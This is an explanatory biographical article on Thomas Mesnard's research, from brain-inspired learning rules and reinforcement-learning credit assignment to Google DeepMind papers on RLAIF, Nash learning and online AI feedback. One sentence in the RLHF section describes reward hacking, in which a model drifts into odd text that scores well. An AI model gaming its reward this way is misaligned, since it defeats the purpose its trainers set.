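# Thomas Mesnard: from models of learning in the brain to language models at Google DeepMind

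## Who is Thomas Mesnard, and what was his early research on the brain?

Thomas Mesnard is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. His first papers, starting in 2015, present models of how a brain might learn. Around 2019 his papers shift to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and since 2023 they have increasingly been about training large language models.

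Little has been published about Mesnard as a person. The best evidence is the affiliation lines on his papers and dblp's *Thomas Mesnard*, a computer-science bibliography entry that covers his papers from 2015 to mid-2024. LLMpeople's *Thomas Mesnard*, a third-party profile last reviewed in April 2026, covers his DeepMind post. Almost all his publications have several authors, so the results attributed to him here are usually those of a group.

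His education is only partly on record. A 2016 paper he wrote with Wulfram Gerstner and Johanni Brea lists him at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, as does a 2018 paper. Gerstner and Brea were at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, but the joint paper is his only known tie to EPFL and doesn't show that he studied there. Papers first posted in 2015, and another from 2019, list him at Mila, Yoshua Bengio's deep-learning institute at the University of Montreal. Mila's *Thomas Mesnard* page lists him under "Alumni", with no dates, role or degree. He may have been a student in Paris who made research visits to Montreal, but this is a guess. His only publicly recorded degree is a doctorate from the Polytechnic Institute of Paris in 2023, for the thesis Mesnard (2023), *Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

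### Credit assignment

Most of his work before language models concerns the problem named in his thesis title. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by its weight, and passes on a result. The units are usually arranged in an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer that gives the answer. Training means changing the weights until the answers come close to the targets.

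When a neural network gives a wrong answer, the training method has to determine which of its many weights to change. This is a case of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier step was responsible for a later result. Backpropagation, the standard training method, does this with calculus. It passes the output error backwards, layer by layer, and computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. Together, these numbers form the gradient. Gradient descent uses them to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

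The same problem exists in time. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses its actions by a rule, called its policy, and collects rewards, which are numbers that score how well it is doing. The return is the total reward from a given moment on. If a reward arrives fifty steps after the action that earned it, the agent needs some way to connect the two. Mesnard moved from studying credit across the connections of a network in his brain papers to studying credit across time in his later ones.

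### Why backpropagation looks impossible in a brain

Bengio, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning*, collected six objections to the idea that a brain runs backpropagation:

- The backward computation is purely linear, while real neurons mix linear and non-linear steps.
- The feedback paths would need exact knowledge of how sensitive each neuron was at its operating point during the forward computation.
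- They would also need weights identical to the forward ones, a difficulty known as the weight transport problem.
- Real neurons send spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses, rather than precise continuous values.
- The forward and backward steps would have to alternate on an exact clock.
- It is unclear where the target outputs would come from.

Mesnard is the fourth of five authors on the August 2016 version of that paper. dblp does not list it among his works, and nothing indicates what he contributed.

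Synapses, the junctions between neurons, demonstrably change strength depending on when the neurons fire. A synapse tends to get stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The effect fades once the gap grows past a few tens of milliseconds. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, and Gerstner's 1996 work is among the early sources for it.

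Bengio, Mesnard and colleagues (2015), in *STDP as presynaptic activity times rate of change of postsynaptic activity*, proposed that the timing pattern follows from a rule that doesn't use spike times. In their rule, a synapse changes in proportion to the sender's firing rate multiplied by the rate of change of the receiver's activity. When that activity is rising, the rule strengthens the synapse, and the receiver is more likely to fire shortly after an incoming spike than shortly before it. When it is falling, the rule weakens the synapse, and the receiver is more likely to fire shortly before an incoming spike. They tested the rule on simulated spikes drawn from 500 random sequences of firing rates, and the relation between timing and weight change was close to the curve that biologists had measured.

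This rule is attractive for machine learning because it performs gradient descent if every neuron's activity drifts in the direction that reduces the network's error. Bengio and colleagues took that idea from a 2007 talk by Geoffrey Hinton, and they acknowledged that why neurons would drift that way was "not completely answered". They also pointed out that some synapses do not follow the STDP pattern.

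The same five authors returned to the question in 2017 with *STDP-Compatible Approximation of Backpropagation in an Energy-Based Model*, published in *Neural Computation*. The paper supplies part of the missing condition by showing that, after a small push on a network's outputs, the first changes in the activity of its hidden neurons correspond to the error signals that backpropagation would compute for them.

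### Equilibrium propagation

Bengio and Benjamin Scellier, a collaborator on several of these papers, developed the full learning method, and Mesnard's next papers build on their work. *Equilibrium Propagation* (Scellier and Bengio, 2016) starts from a network whose connections run both ways with equal weight. Every state of such a network has an "energy", a number that is low when neurons with strong positive connections are active together. Left alone, the network settles into a state of low energy. Training on one example takes three steps.

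1. **Free phase.** Hold the input neurons at the values of the example and let all the others settle. The output neurons now show the network's prediction.
2. **Nudged phase.** Keep the inputs fixed and pull each output neuron weakly towards its target, with a force equal to a small number β times the distance still to go. Because connections run both ways, the disturbance spreads back into the hidden layers, and the network settles into a slightly different state.
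3. **Update.** Change each weight by Δw = η(nudged product − free product), where each product is the firing rate of the neuron at one end of the connection times the rate of the neuron at the other, and η is a small learning rate.

For example, if the two neurons joined by a connection fire at rates 0.5 and 0.4 in the free phase, the product of their rates is 0.20. If they fire at 0.6 and 0.5 in the nudged phase, the product is 0.30. With η = 0.1, the connection strengthens by 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01, because its two neurons were more active together in the better state.

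The update rule is local, meaning that it uses only information available at the two ends of the connection. Scellier and Bengio proved that these local changes nevertheless follow the exact gradient of the squared output error as β shrinks towards zero. They also linked the method to spike timing. If synapses obey a close variant of the STDP rule while the network moves from the free state to the nudged one, the changes add up to the same difference of products.

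The same neurons do the same kind of computation in both phases, which answers the objection about a separate linear error circuit. The method worked on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, where networks with one to three hidden layers made no errors on the training images and misclassified 2 to 3 per cent of new ones. It was slow on an ordinary computer because settling takes many small steps. Two of the six objections remained unanswered. The neurons still exchanged smooth rates rather than spikes, and the weights still had to be symmetric. Scellier and Bengio thought the symmetry requirement was perhaps the most important open point.

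### The 2016 experiment with spikes

In *Towards deep learning with spiking neurons in energy based models*, Mesnard, Gerstner and Brea (2016) replaced the smooth units with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a common simplified model in which incoming signals raise a voltage that steadily leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, resets and pauses for a few milliseconds. Its firing rate can't be read off at a given instant, so each synapse keeps a running average of recent spikes and uses that in the update. The network subtracts the free product from the weight just before the target arrives, and adds the nudged product once the target has acted for a while.

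An important change to the nudge was to blend the target signal with a neuron's normal input, so that more weight on the target means less on the rest of the network. Adding the target signal to the full input would cause runaway activity late in training, when prediction and target nearly agree.

They tested the network on a nonlinear formula that converts the two joint angles of a two-jointed arm into the two coordinates of its tip, rather than on digit recognition. They chose this task because energy-based networks tend to have several separate low-energy states, which are useful for storing distinct memories but might cause problems when the output should vary smoothly with the input.

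The rate-based network learned the task with 400 hidden neurons but could not learn it without a hidden layer. The spiking version had 300 hidden neurons, plus 20 neurons for each input and output number. It did not learn the target perfectly, but its predictions were much more accurate than those of a network with no hidden layer. Mesnard and colleagues suspected that the spiking network had not settled properly in the free phase, since proper settling had also mattered in the rate-based runs. That is plausible, but the two set-ups also differed in the number of hidden neurons, the learning rate and the length of the phases, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of using spikes. The researchers called the results preliminary, which seems right.

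Their version also required each synapse to weaken at the end of one phase and strengthen at the end of the next, which left open how the brain would time the switch. They suggested that slow brain rhythms called theta waves, or chemical signals that can reverse the sign of a synaptic change, could control it.

### Doing without symmetric weights

*Generalization of Equilibrium Propagation to Vector Field Dynamics* (Scellier, Goyal and colleagues, 2018), on which Mesnard was fourth of five authors, dealt with the other remaining objection by dropping the energy function. This let forward and backward connections have different weights, while the two-phase procedure stayed the same.

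The new procedure does not always follow the true gradient. Computing that gradient requires inverting a matrix that records how each neuron's movement depends on every other neuron's state. The procedure in effect uses the transpose of that matrix, with rows and columns swapped. If influence between neurons is symmetric, the two matrices are the same and the method follows the true gradient. The less symmetric it is, the further the update can point away from that gradient. There is also no general guarantee that such a network settles. In Scellier and colleagues' MNIST runs the error still fell consistently, so symmetry is evidently not a strict requirement, but they had no theory of how much asymmetry learning can tolerate.

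### Ghost units

*Ghost Units Yield Biologically Plausible Backprop in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is Mesnard's last and most developed paper on the brain. He and Gaëtan Vignoud contributed equally to it, and their co-authors were João Sacramento of Zurich, Walter Senn of Bern, and Bengio. Sacramento, Senn and Bengio had published a related, more detailed model in 2018, built on neurons with several compartments. The 2019 paper simplifies the idea by using neurons with only one compartment.

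In a network with two-way connections, the upper layers constantly send signals down, even when there is no error, and nothing distinguishes this background feedback from a correction. The proposed remedy is to add a second population of cells, inhibitory "ghost units", beside each hidden layer. They take input from the neurons of their own layer and none from the layer above. During the free phase, their connections adjust until their inhibition cancels the feedback from above. When the outputs are then nudged, the feedback changes but the ghost units' inhibition stays the same, and the difference between the two is the error.

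Suppose an output neuron fires at 0.5 and feeds back to a hidden neuron through a weight of 2. The hidden neuron receives 1.0 from the output neuron and −1.0 from the ghost units, and the two cancel. If a nudge raises the output neuron's firing rate to 0.55, the feedback becomes 1.1 while the inhibition stays at 1.0, which leaves the hidden neuron with 0.1. In symbols, the difference is W[ρ(s + e) − ρ(s)], where W is the feedback weight, s is the output neuron's state, e is the nudge and ρ is the function that turns a state into a firing rate. For a small nudge, this is close to W·ρ′(s)·e, where ρ′ is the slope of ρ. This is the expression backpropagation uses to pass an error down one layer.

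The theorem behind this has three main assumptions: the ghost units have finished learning to cancel the feedback, the nudge is small, and the feedback weights equal the forward ones. Even then, the approximation may get worse with each extra layer, though a smaller nudge can offset this. The assumption of equal weights is weight transport again, and in the main simulations the program copied the forward weights to the feedback connections. Mesnard and colleagues also ran versions with fixed random feedback weights, which rely on feedback alignment, an effect in which the forward weights gradually line up with the feedback weights.

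They built two models. Model A has one ghost unit for every neuron in the layer above, and learns the cancellation slowly throughout training. Model B needs far fewer (5 ghost units for 10 output neurons) but has to relearn the cancellation quickly for every new image. The scores below are percentages of MNIST test images classified correctly.

| Model | Hidden neurons | Copied feedback weights | Fixed random feedback weights |
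|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 97.66 | 97.47 |
| A | 500 | 98.27 | 98.12 |
| A | two layers of 500 | 97.86 | 98.05 |
| A, all weights changing in both phases | 500 | 96.57 | not tested |
| B | 500 | 98.13 | 98.01 |
| B | two layers of 500 | 98.13 | 98.21 |

For comparison, the paper cites 98.33 per cent for an ordinary network with two layers of 800 neurons trained by backpropagation, and 98.04 per cent for the 2018 multi-compartment model. In a one-layer version of Model B, the computed gradients were within about 7 per cent of the real ones.

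These scores are good, and those with random feedback are more informative because they do not depend on copying weights. But the title refers to deep networks, and the experiments stop at two hidden layers. The second layer raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and in Model A with copied weights it lowered accuracy by 0.4. MNIST is too easy to show whether the errors stay accurate through many layers, where credit assignment gets hard. A brain presumably does not freeze one set of synapses while another learns, and when the simulation stopped doing this, accuracy fell to 96.57% and training became harder to keep stable.

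Mesnard and colleagues conceded that a one-to-one match between ghost units and neurons is biologically implausible, and that Model B's rapid relearning might need help from chemical signals. They proposed combining the two models, building a version with spiking neurons, and extending the work to deep reinforcement learning. The dblp list of Mesnard's papers includes none of these follow-ups. From 2020 on, his papers address credit assignment only as a problem for artificial agents.

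## What did he work on at DeepMind before language models?

Mesnard was at DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, by December 2019, when a paper listed him and its ten other authors there. The ghost-units paper listed him at Mila in November 2019, but researchers often give the affiliation they had when they did the work, so he may have moved earlier that year.

He seems to have done his doctoral research while at DeepMind, since the two papers he led in these years give no other affiliation for him. The dblp entry for his thesis gives the title, university and year, but no supervisor, jury or defence date. His supervisor may have been Éric Moulines, who co-wrote both papers and worked at École Polytechnique, a member school of the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, but this is only a guess from the author lists.

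### Separating skill from luck

Most of the agents in these papers learn by a policy gradient method. The agent plays through an episode, and for each action it took, the method changes the policy in proportion to

∇ log π(a|x) × (G − V(x))

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation x. The first factor is the direction to move the policy's weights to make that choice more likely. G is the return that followed, and V(x) is the baseline, the average return from that situation. The update makes the action more likely if the return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

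G also contains the effects of chance and of everything the agent did later. These cancel out over enough episodes, but that can take billions of steps. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays a friendly football match with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but her team wins because her partner Megan is excellent. The ordinary baseline reflects a partner of average strength, so the win looks better than expected and the update reinforces Alice's mistakes.

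The agent needs each action's advantage, which is how much higher the average return is after that action than after the policy's usual mix of actions. Mesnard and his co-authors tried several ways of estimating the advantage with less noise.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned the usual question around. Instead of predicting the return from the action, their method looks at the outcome and estimates how likely it is that the agent had taken that action. Mesnard was the third of eleven authors. The version based on returns computes the advantage of action a as the average, over episodes that begin with a, of

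(1 − π(a|x) / h(a|x,Z)) × Z

where Z is the return and h(a|x,Z) is the probability that the agent chose a, given that the return came to Z. If the outcome carries no information about the action, h equals π and the action gets no credit.

Suppose a policy chooses actions A and B equally often. A returns 10 points 80 per cent of the time, B returns 10 points 20 per cent of the time, and both otherwise return zero. When the return is 10, the probability that the agent chose A is 0.8, so a win after A gets a credit of (1 − 0.5/0.8) × 10 = 3.75. A win after B gets (1 − 0.5/0.2) × 10 = −15, because such a win is probably luck. Subtracting the ordinary baseline of 5 would give both wins +5. On average, A gets 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 and B gets 0.2 × (−15) = −3. These are the true advantages, since the average return is 8 for A, 2 for B and 5 for the policy.

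In the same example, the rare, large correction of −15 makes the learning signal slightly noisier than the ordinary baseline does, with a variance of about 28 compared with 25. Dividing by a small h also magnifies any error in estimating h.

The agent has to learn h from experience by training a classifier to predict the action from the situation and the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected this to be easier than learning a full model of the environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. They also derived a version that uses later states instead of the return. It multiplies each later reward by h/π, where h is now the probability of the action given the state the agent reached. This lets one episode update the estimates for actions the agent did not take.

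They compared both versions with actor-critic, a standard policy gradient method with a learned baseline, on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs each:

- **Shortcut.** At every step along a chain of states, the agent can jump to the goal or move one state along, and each step costs a point. The state version switched to the shortcut faster than actor-critic.
- **Delayed effect.** The first choice decides whether the final reward is good or bad, but the states in between look identical and give random rewards. The state version coped best with the noise. The return version did no better than actor-critic, because it had to model the noise in order to use the return.
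- **Ambiguous bandit.** The agent makes one choice between two actions whose rewards overlap, with averages of 1 and 2. Both versions beat the policy gradient. When the agent could not see which state it had reached, only the return version did.

So the better version depended on the task, and all the tasks were tiny. Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems to future work. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues called the method "still largely theoretical" and asked how an agent could learn the hindsight probabilities from limited data. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also deals with the difficulty of estimating the ratio in practice.

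### Counterfactual credit assignment

Mesnard and Théophane Weber were joint first authors of the next paper, published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Mesnard and colleagues kept the ordinary policy gradient but let the baseline use information from after the action. Alice learns how good Megan is only during the match. A baseline that includes Megan's ability predicts a win, so the win changes Alice's policy very little.

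The extra information must not make it any easier to guess which action the agent chose in a given situation. If the baseline could use the final return itself, it would match the return after every action, the difference would always be zero, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent in effect attributes every outcome to chance.

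Action probabilities always sum to one, so raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of others. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged, provided the baseline does not vary with the action chosen. If it does vary, its effects on the update no longer cancel out. Mesnard and colleagues proved that when the baseline uses information independent of the action, the average update stays correct and the variance of the advantage estimate is never higher than with the ordinary baseline, a guarantee that hindsight credit assignment lacks.

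The agent has to learn which later events count as luck. One network processes the whole episode and produces a summary. It is trained to make the summary useful for predicting the return, and is penalised if a second network can use the summary to predict the action. The agent doesn't need a model of its environment.

The clearest test is a small grid world called Key-to-Door. In the first room, the agent can pick up a key, which gives no immediate reward. In the second, it collects ten apples, and in the last, it gets 1 point for opening a door if it has the key. In the high-variance version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 point or all worth 10. An agent that collects every apple but never takes the key therefore gets 10 or 100 points, and its ordinary baseline is 55. The table gives the learning signal for this agent.

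| Baseline | Action | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (55) | took the key and opened the door | +46 | −44 |
| Ordinary (55) | did not | +45 | −45 |
| Hindsight (100 or 10) | took the key and opened the door | +1 | +1 |
| Hindsight (100 or 10) | did not | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary baseline, the key makes a difference of only 1, which is hard to detect among swings of about 90. The baseline can safely include the apples' value because that value does not depend on whether the agent took the key.

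In the experiments, actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80 per cent chance of opening the door in the high-variance version. The counterfactual method solved the task much sooner and also beat both versions of hindsight credit assignment. When every apple was worth 1 point, actor-critic and the counterfactual method both solved the task perfectly, while the two hindsight versions struggled even with the apples. These results are medians over ten runs.

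Another test combined as many as six tasks in one episode. In each task, the agent chose between two coloured boxes in one room and got the reward in a later room, often after visiting rooms that belonged to other tasks. Rewards ranged from 2 to 100 points, depending on the task. The counterfactual method learned all the tasks within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, actor-critic had still learned only the tasks with large rewards.

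The method's weak point is that training enforces the independence condition only approximately. In a simpler one-step task, the counterfactual method performed well under heavy noise but did worse when there was almost none. Some information about the action had leaked into the summary, so the agent attributed part of its own success to chance. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers weakened the penalty. They acknowledged that a poor classifier biases learning and left more complex environments for future work.

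### Quantile credit assignment

In *Quantile Credit Assignment* (2023), Mesnard, Chen and colleagues dropped the independence penalty and defined luck as the rank of a return among those the same action could have produced. A return at quantile 0.9, for example, is better than 90 per cent of them. A network learns the range of possible returns for each action. The method finds the rank of the return the agent got and works out what every action would have returned at that rank. The baseline is the average of these returns, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

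For example, suppose that A's returns are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and B's from 2 to 12, and the policy chooses each half the time. The agent takes A and gets 9, which is quantile 0.9. B would have returned 11 at the same quantile, so the baseline is 10, the average of the two, and the signal is −1. This is correct, because A returns 1 point less than the policy on average. The ordinary baseline is the policy's average return, 6, so the signal would be +3 and would push the agent towards the worse action.

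Mesnard and colleagues proved that this baseline gives the correct average update and an advantage estimate no noisier than the usual one. But the proof requires the learned quantiles to be exact, and a real network only approximates them. Large errors in this baseline bias the policy, unlike errors in an ordinary baseline.

They also built a hindsight version, which estimates the rank from the rest of the episode as well as from the return. Their example is a drive home by one of several routes. Bad weather slows down every route, so a driver who sees the weather can better judge how lucky the trip was.

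They ran each method 20 times on three tasks. Besides the policy gradient and the counterfactual method, they tested an agent that learned the full distribution of returns but used only the distribution's average as the baseline. This agent was a useful control because learning the distribution can improve an agent even without improving credit assignment.

In a harder Key-to-Door task, with apples worth −8 or 8.2 points, the policy gradient never learned to open the door. The control agent made some progress, and the quantile method did much better. Its hindsight version matched the counterfactual method and varied less between runs. In another version of the task, where the middle room gave random rewards at every step, the policy gradient and the counterfactual method failed, while the control agent and both quantile methods succeeded.

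The last task was a series of rooms in which the agent had to choose the better of two coloured squares. The reward included random noise, and the next room revealed how much. Both methods that used this later information came close to the maximum of 9 correct choices. The policy gradient and the control agent got 4.5, the same as guessing, and the plain quantile method did only slightly better.

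The results are more mixed than the paper's claim of a significant improvement over earlier methods. The hindsight version beat the counterfactual method on one task out of three and roughly tied on the others. On the task where the hindsight version won, the control agent also succeeded, so much of the gain probably came from learning the distribution. The more practical advantage may be that the quantile methods were easier to tune, though this is the researchers' own impression. Mesnard and colleagues presented the work as a talk at ICML 2023. As with the earlier methods, they left tests in more realistic environments for later.

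### Curiosity and a survey of the field

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022), on which Mesnard was the fourth of six authors, applied a similar idea to exploration. A curious agent gets a bonus when it fails to predict what happens next. This leads it to new places but can also trap it in front of a "noisy TV", a source of endless random images. The paper compares this to betting on a hidden dice roll, where someone who knows the rules can't predict a loss but can explain it afterwards. The method therefore learns a summary of the random part of each outcome and gives it to the predictor, so that the bonus depends on what the agent could still learn. As in the counterfactual method, the summary has to be independent of the situation and the action, because otherwise it could simply contain the outcome. The agent set a new best result for exploring the video game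 *Montezuma's Revenge* when the game randomly repeated some of the agent's actions, and did as well as before when the game didn't.

Mesnard and six others also wrote *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024. The survey describes the field as fragmented, with no agreed mathematical definition of credit. It defines the problem as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome, and compares methods on that basis, but gives no definitive answer to what credit should be. It leaves out the assignment of credit to individual weights in a network, which was the subject of Mesnard's brain papers.

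### Work with Rémi Munos and Johan Ferret

Rémi Munos, a DeepMind researcher, was his most frequent co-author in this period. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Mesnard, Thomas* lists seven papers, one of them twice. Munos co-wrote five: the hindsight, counterfactual, quantile and curiosity papers, and one on training language models from preferences. He is the last author on all three credit-assignment papers, a position that often goes to the senior researcher.

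Johan Ferret co-wrote both of the papers without Munos, the survey and the paper about training language models with AI feedback. Ferret had come to credit assignment separately, through a doctorate at Google Brain and Inria Lille, a French public research centre. The thesis, *On Actions that Matter* (Ferret, 2022), is about credit assignment and interpretability in reinforcement learning, and Weber was on the jury. Pignatelli and colleagues describe one of its chapters as the only earlier attempt they knew of to survey their subject. Ferret now also works on language models at Google DeepMind.

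### What has become of these ideas?

Researchers still cite this work. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) cites the survey and both papers Mesnard led, along with a 2025 workshop paper on improving hindsight credit assignment. *Look Back* (2026) cites the quantile paper but uses counterfactual world models, which are learned simulators of what would have happened otherwise. The counterfactual method was designed to work without such a model.

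The same problem comes up in training language models. Course slides from Télécom SudParis, a French engineering school, describe preference training as reinforcement learning in which each action is the next token (a word or part of one) and the reward is a preference model's score. A single score for a whole answer gives little information about how each word affected it. The problem is worse for agents that take many steps. The web explainer *Credit Assignment* gives the example of an agent that works for an hour, takes hundreds of steps, produces a disappointing result and has only one score to learn from. Hindsight and quantile baselines address this kind of problem in principle, but it is unclear whether any developer has used them to train a language model.

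## What did he contribute to training language models on preferences?

Mesnard is a co-author of three Google DeepMind papers from 2023 and 2024 on training language models from preferences. He led none of them, and his recorded role is small:

- *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023): fourth of 11 authors, with no statement of who did what.
- *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023): ninth of 18 authors, and not one of the nine marked as equal contributors.
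- *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024): eighth of 12 authors. The contribution statement credits him with having "helped implement initial codebase, gave comments on the paper".

His long-term collaborator Munos led the Nash paper, and Ferret co-wrote the other two. ICML published the first two papers in 2024.

### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

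1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second network learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts those choices. The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, puts the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 2 and 1, for example, predict that people will choose the first answer 73 per cent of the time.
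3. **Train the policy.** The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without it, the model may drift into odd text that scores well but reads badly, which is known as reward hacking.

The third step is close to Mesnard's earlier work. Lee and colleagues used a policy gradient with a learned baseline and listed finer-grained credit assignment from AI feedback as an open question.

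### Replacing the human with an AI

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In 2022, Anthropic researchers had introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using a mixture of human and AI choices. Lee and colleagues set out to compare the two sources directly, which the Anthropic researchers had not done.

Their labeller was the large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. The prompt contained instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and asked for "1" or "2". The researchers used the probability the model gave to each digit, so a label could be 60/40 instead of all or nothing. Having the model write out its reasoning first usually helped.

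The order of the two answers affected which one the model chose. When the researchers swapped them, the large model chose the same position both times in 18 per cent of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56 per cent. They therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, if an answer scores 70 per cent when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, its label is 60 per cent.

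The large model's choices on summaries matched human choices 78 per cent of the time. Earlier researchers had estimated that people agreed with each other on this dataset 73 to 77 per cent of the time.

Lee and colleagues then trained the smallest PaLM 2 model with each kind of feedback and had people compare the answers. Both methods produced longer answers than the starting model, and people often prefer longer ones, so the researchers also estimated win rates for answers of equal length.

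| Human win rate | Summaries | Adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In a separate test of harmless dialogue, raters judged 88 per cent of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76 per cent for RLHF and 64 per cent for the starting model. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human one 67 cents, at 2023 prices and excluding the cost of training annotators.

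These results support the claim that AI labels can replace human ones on these tasks. For summaries, though, adjusting for length removes more than half of the lead over the starting model. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

The paper also introduced a variant called direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. During training, a language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each and rescaled to between −1 and 1. This avoids a problem with ordinary reward models, which learn from the starting model's answers and become less reliable as training changes the model.

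When the smallest PaLM 2 was the judge, people preferred the direct version's summaries to those of ordinary RLAIF 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after adjusting for length. In helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the model at the start of training, and the trained model still beat that starting model 66 per cent of the time.

### Nash learning

A reward model gives every answer a single score, which assumes that answers can be ranked from best to worst. Munos and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail even when each person ranks the answers consistently.

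Suppose three readers rank answers A, B and C. The first ranks them C > A > B, the second B > C > A, and the third A > B > C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best a reward model can do is give all three answers the same score and predict a 50 per cent chance for each pair, when the majority's choice in each pair is actually preferred 67 per cent of the time.

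Munos and colleagues therefore trained a preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability, P(y ≻ y′), that a person would prefer y to y′. This leaves the question of what the policy should aim for when no answer is best. Their solution comes from game theory. Two policies each write an answer, and the preference model decides which wins. The Nash equilibrium is the policy π* that does best against its toughest opponent:

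π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

No other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always answered A would lose to C two times out of three.

The researchers argued that this better reflects the diversity of human preferences. In a similar example with three groups of people, one slightly smaller than the others, a policy trained to maximise reward gives everyone the same answer. A small change in the population can change that answer, but it shifts the equilibrium only slightly. The paper does not settle the long-running question of how often real preferences form such circles.

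Their algorithm, Nash-MD (for "mirror descent"), finds the equilibrium of a version of the game that penalises policies for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the starting model. Each round has three steps:

1. **Build an opponent.** Blend the current policy with the reference by multiplying their probabilities: opponent(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ). Here η is the step size and τ is the strength of the penalty.
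2. **Compare.** Work out how often each possible answer would beat the opponent.
3. **Update.** Multiply the opponent's probability for each answer by e^(η × win rate), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the new policy.

Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the reference gives each a third. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, one round changes the policy's probabilities to about 49, 29 and 22 per cent. C gains because it beats A, which the policy chooses too often.

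Munos and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the equilibrium, with a bound on its distance that is inversely proportional to the number of rounds. A policy that only plays against itself can circle around the equilibrium instead. In other methods, only the average of the policies converges, so they have to store many past policies, which takes a lot of memory with large language models.

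The proof applies to a policy that lists a probability for every possible answer. A language model can't do that, so the practical version approximates the blend one token at a time and uses a policy gradient. The learning signal is the probability of winning minus ½, with the same penalty for moving away from the reference. The ½ is a baseline that needs no training, because any answer has an even chance against itself.

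They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, using PaLM 2 Large rather than people to judge the summaries. The table shows how often each version beat an RLHF model. The first column gives the weight of the starting model in the opponent.

| Weight of starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (plays against itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
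| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (plays only against the starting model) | 14.8% |

The best version clearly beat RLHF, but the result depended heavily on the blend. Munos and colleagues said the experiment was meant to show that the method can work in practice. They did not claim that either approach was superior, because the two relied on different learned models.

### Online AI feedback

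Guo and colleagues worked on a family of simpler methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the chosen one and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured relative to the starting model.

DPO normally uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training, often between answers that another model wrote. As the policy changes, its own answers become less and less like those in the set. The policy then gets no feedback on its current mistakes, and it can overfit the old comparisons.

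Their method, online AI feedback, collects the comparisons during training. The current model writes two answers to a prompt, an AI judge picks the better one, and DPO or a similar method immediately updates the model, which then writes the next pair. People could in principle judge the answers, but the researchers found that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples.

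In the summarisation test, ordinary DPO got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. Human raters who compared the best version of each preferred the online model's summaries 64 per cent of the time and the ordinary model's 8 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. The figures were 59 and 20 per cent for helpful dialogue, and 60 and 4 per cent for harmless dialogue. When raters compared summaries from four models at once, they chose online DPO 58 per cent of the time, ordinary DPO 7 per cent, RLHF 6 per cent and RLAIF 3 per cent, with ties in the other 26 per cent. Online DPO wrote longer answers, but it also scored higher among answers of similar length.

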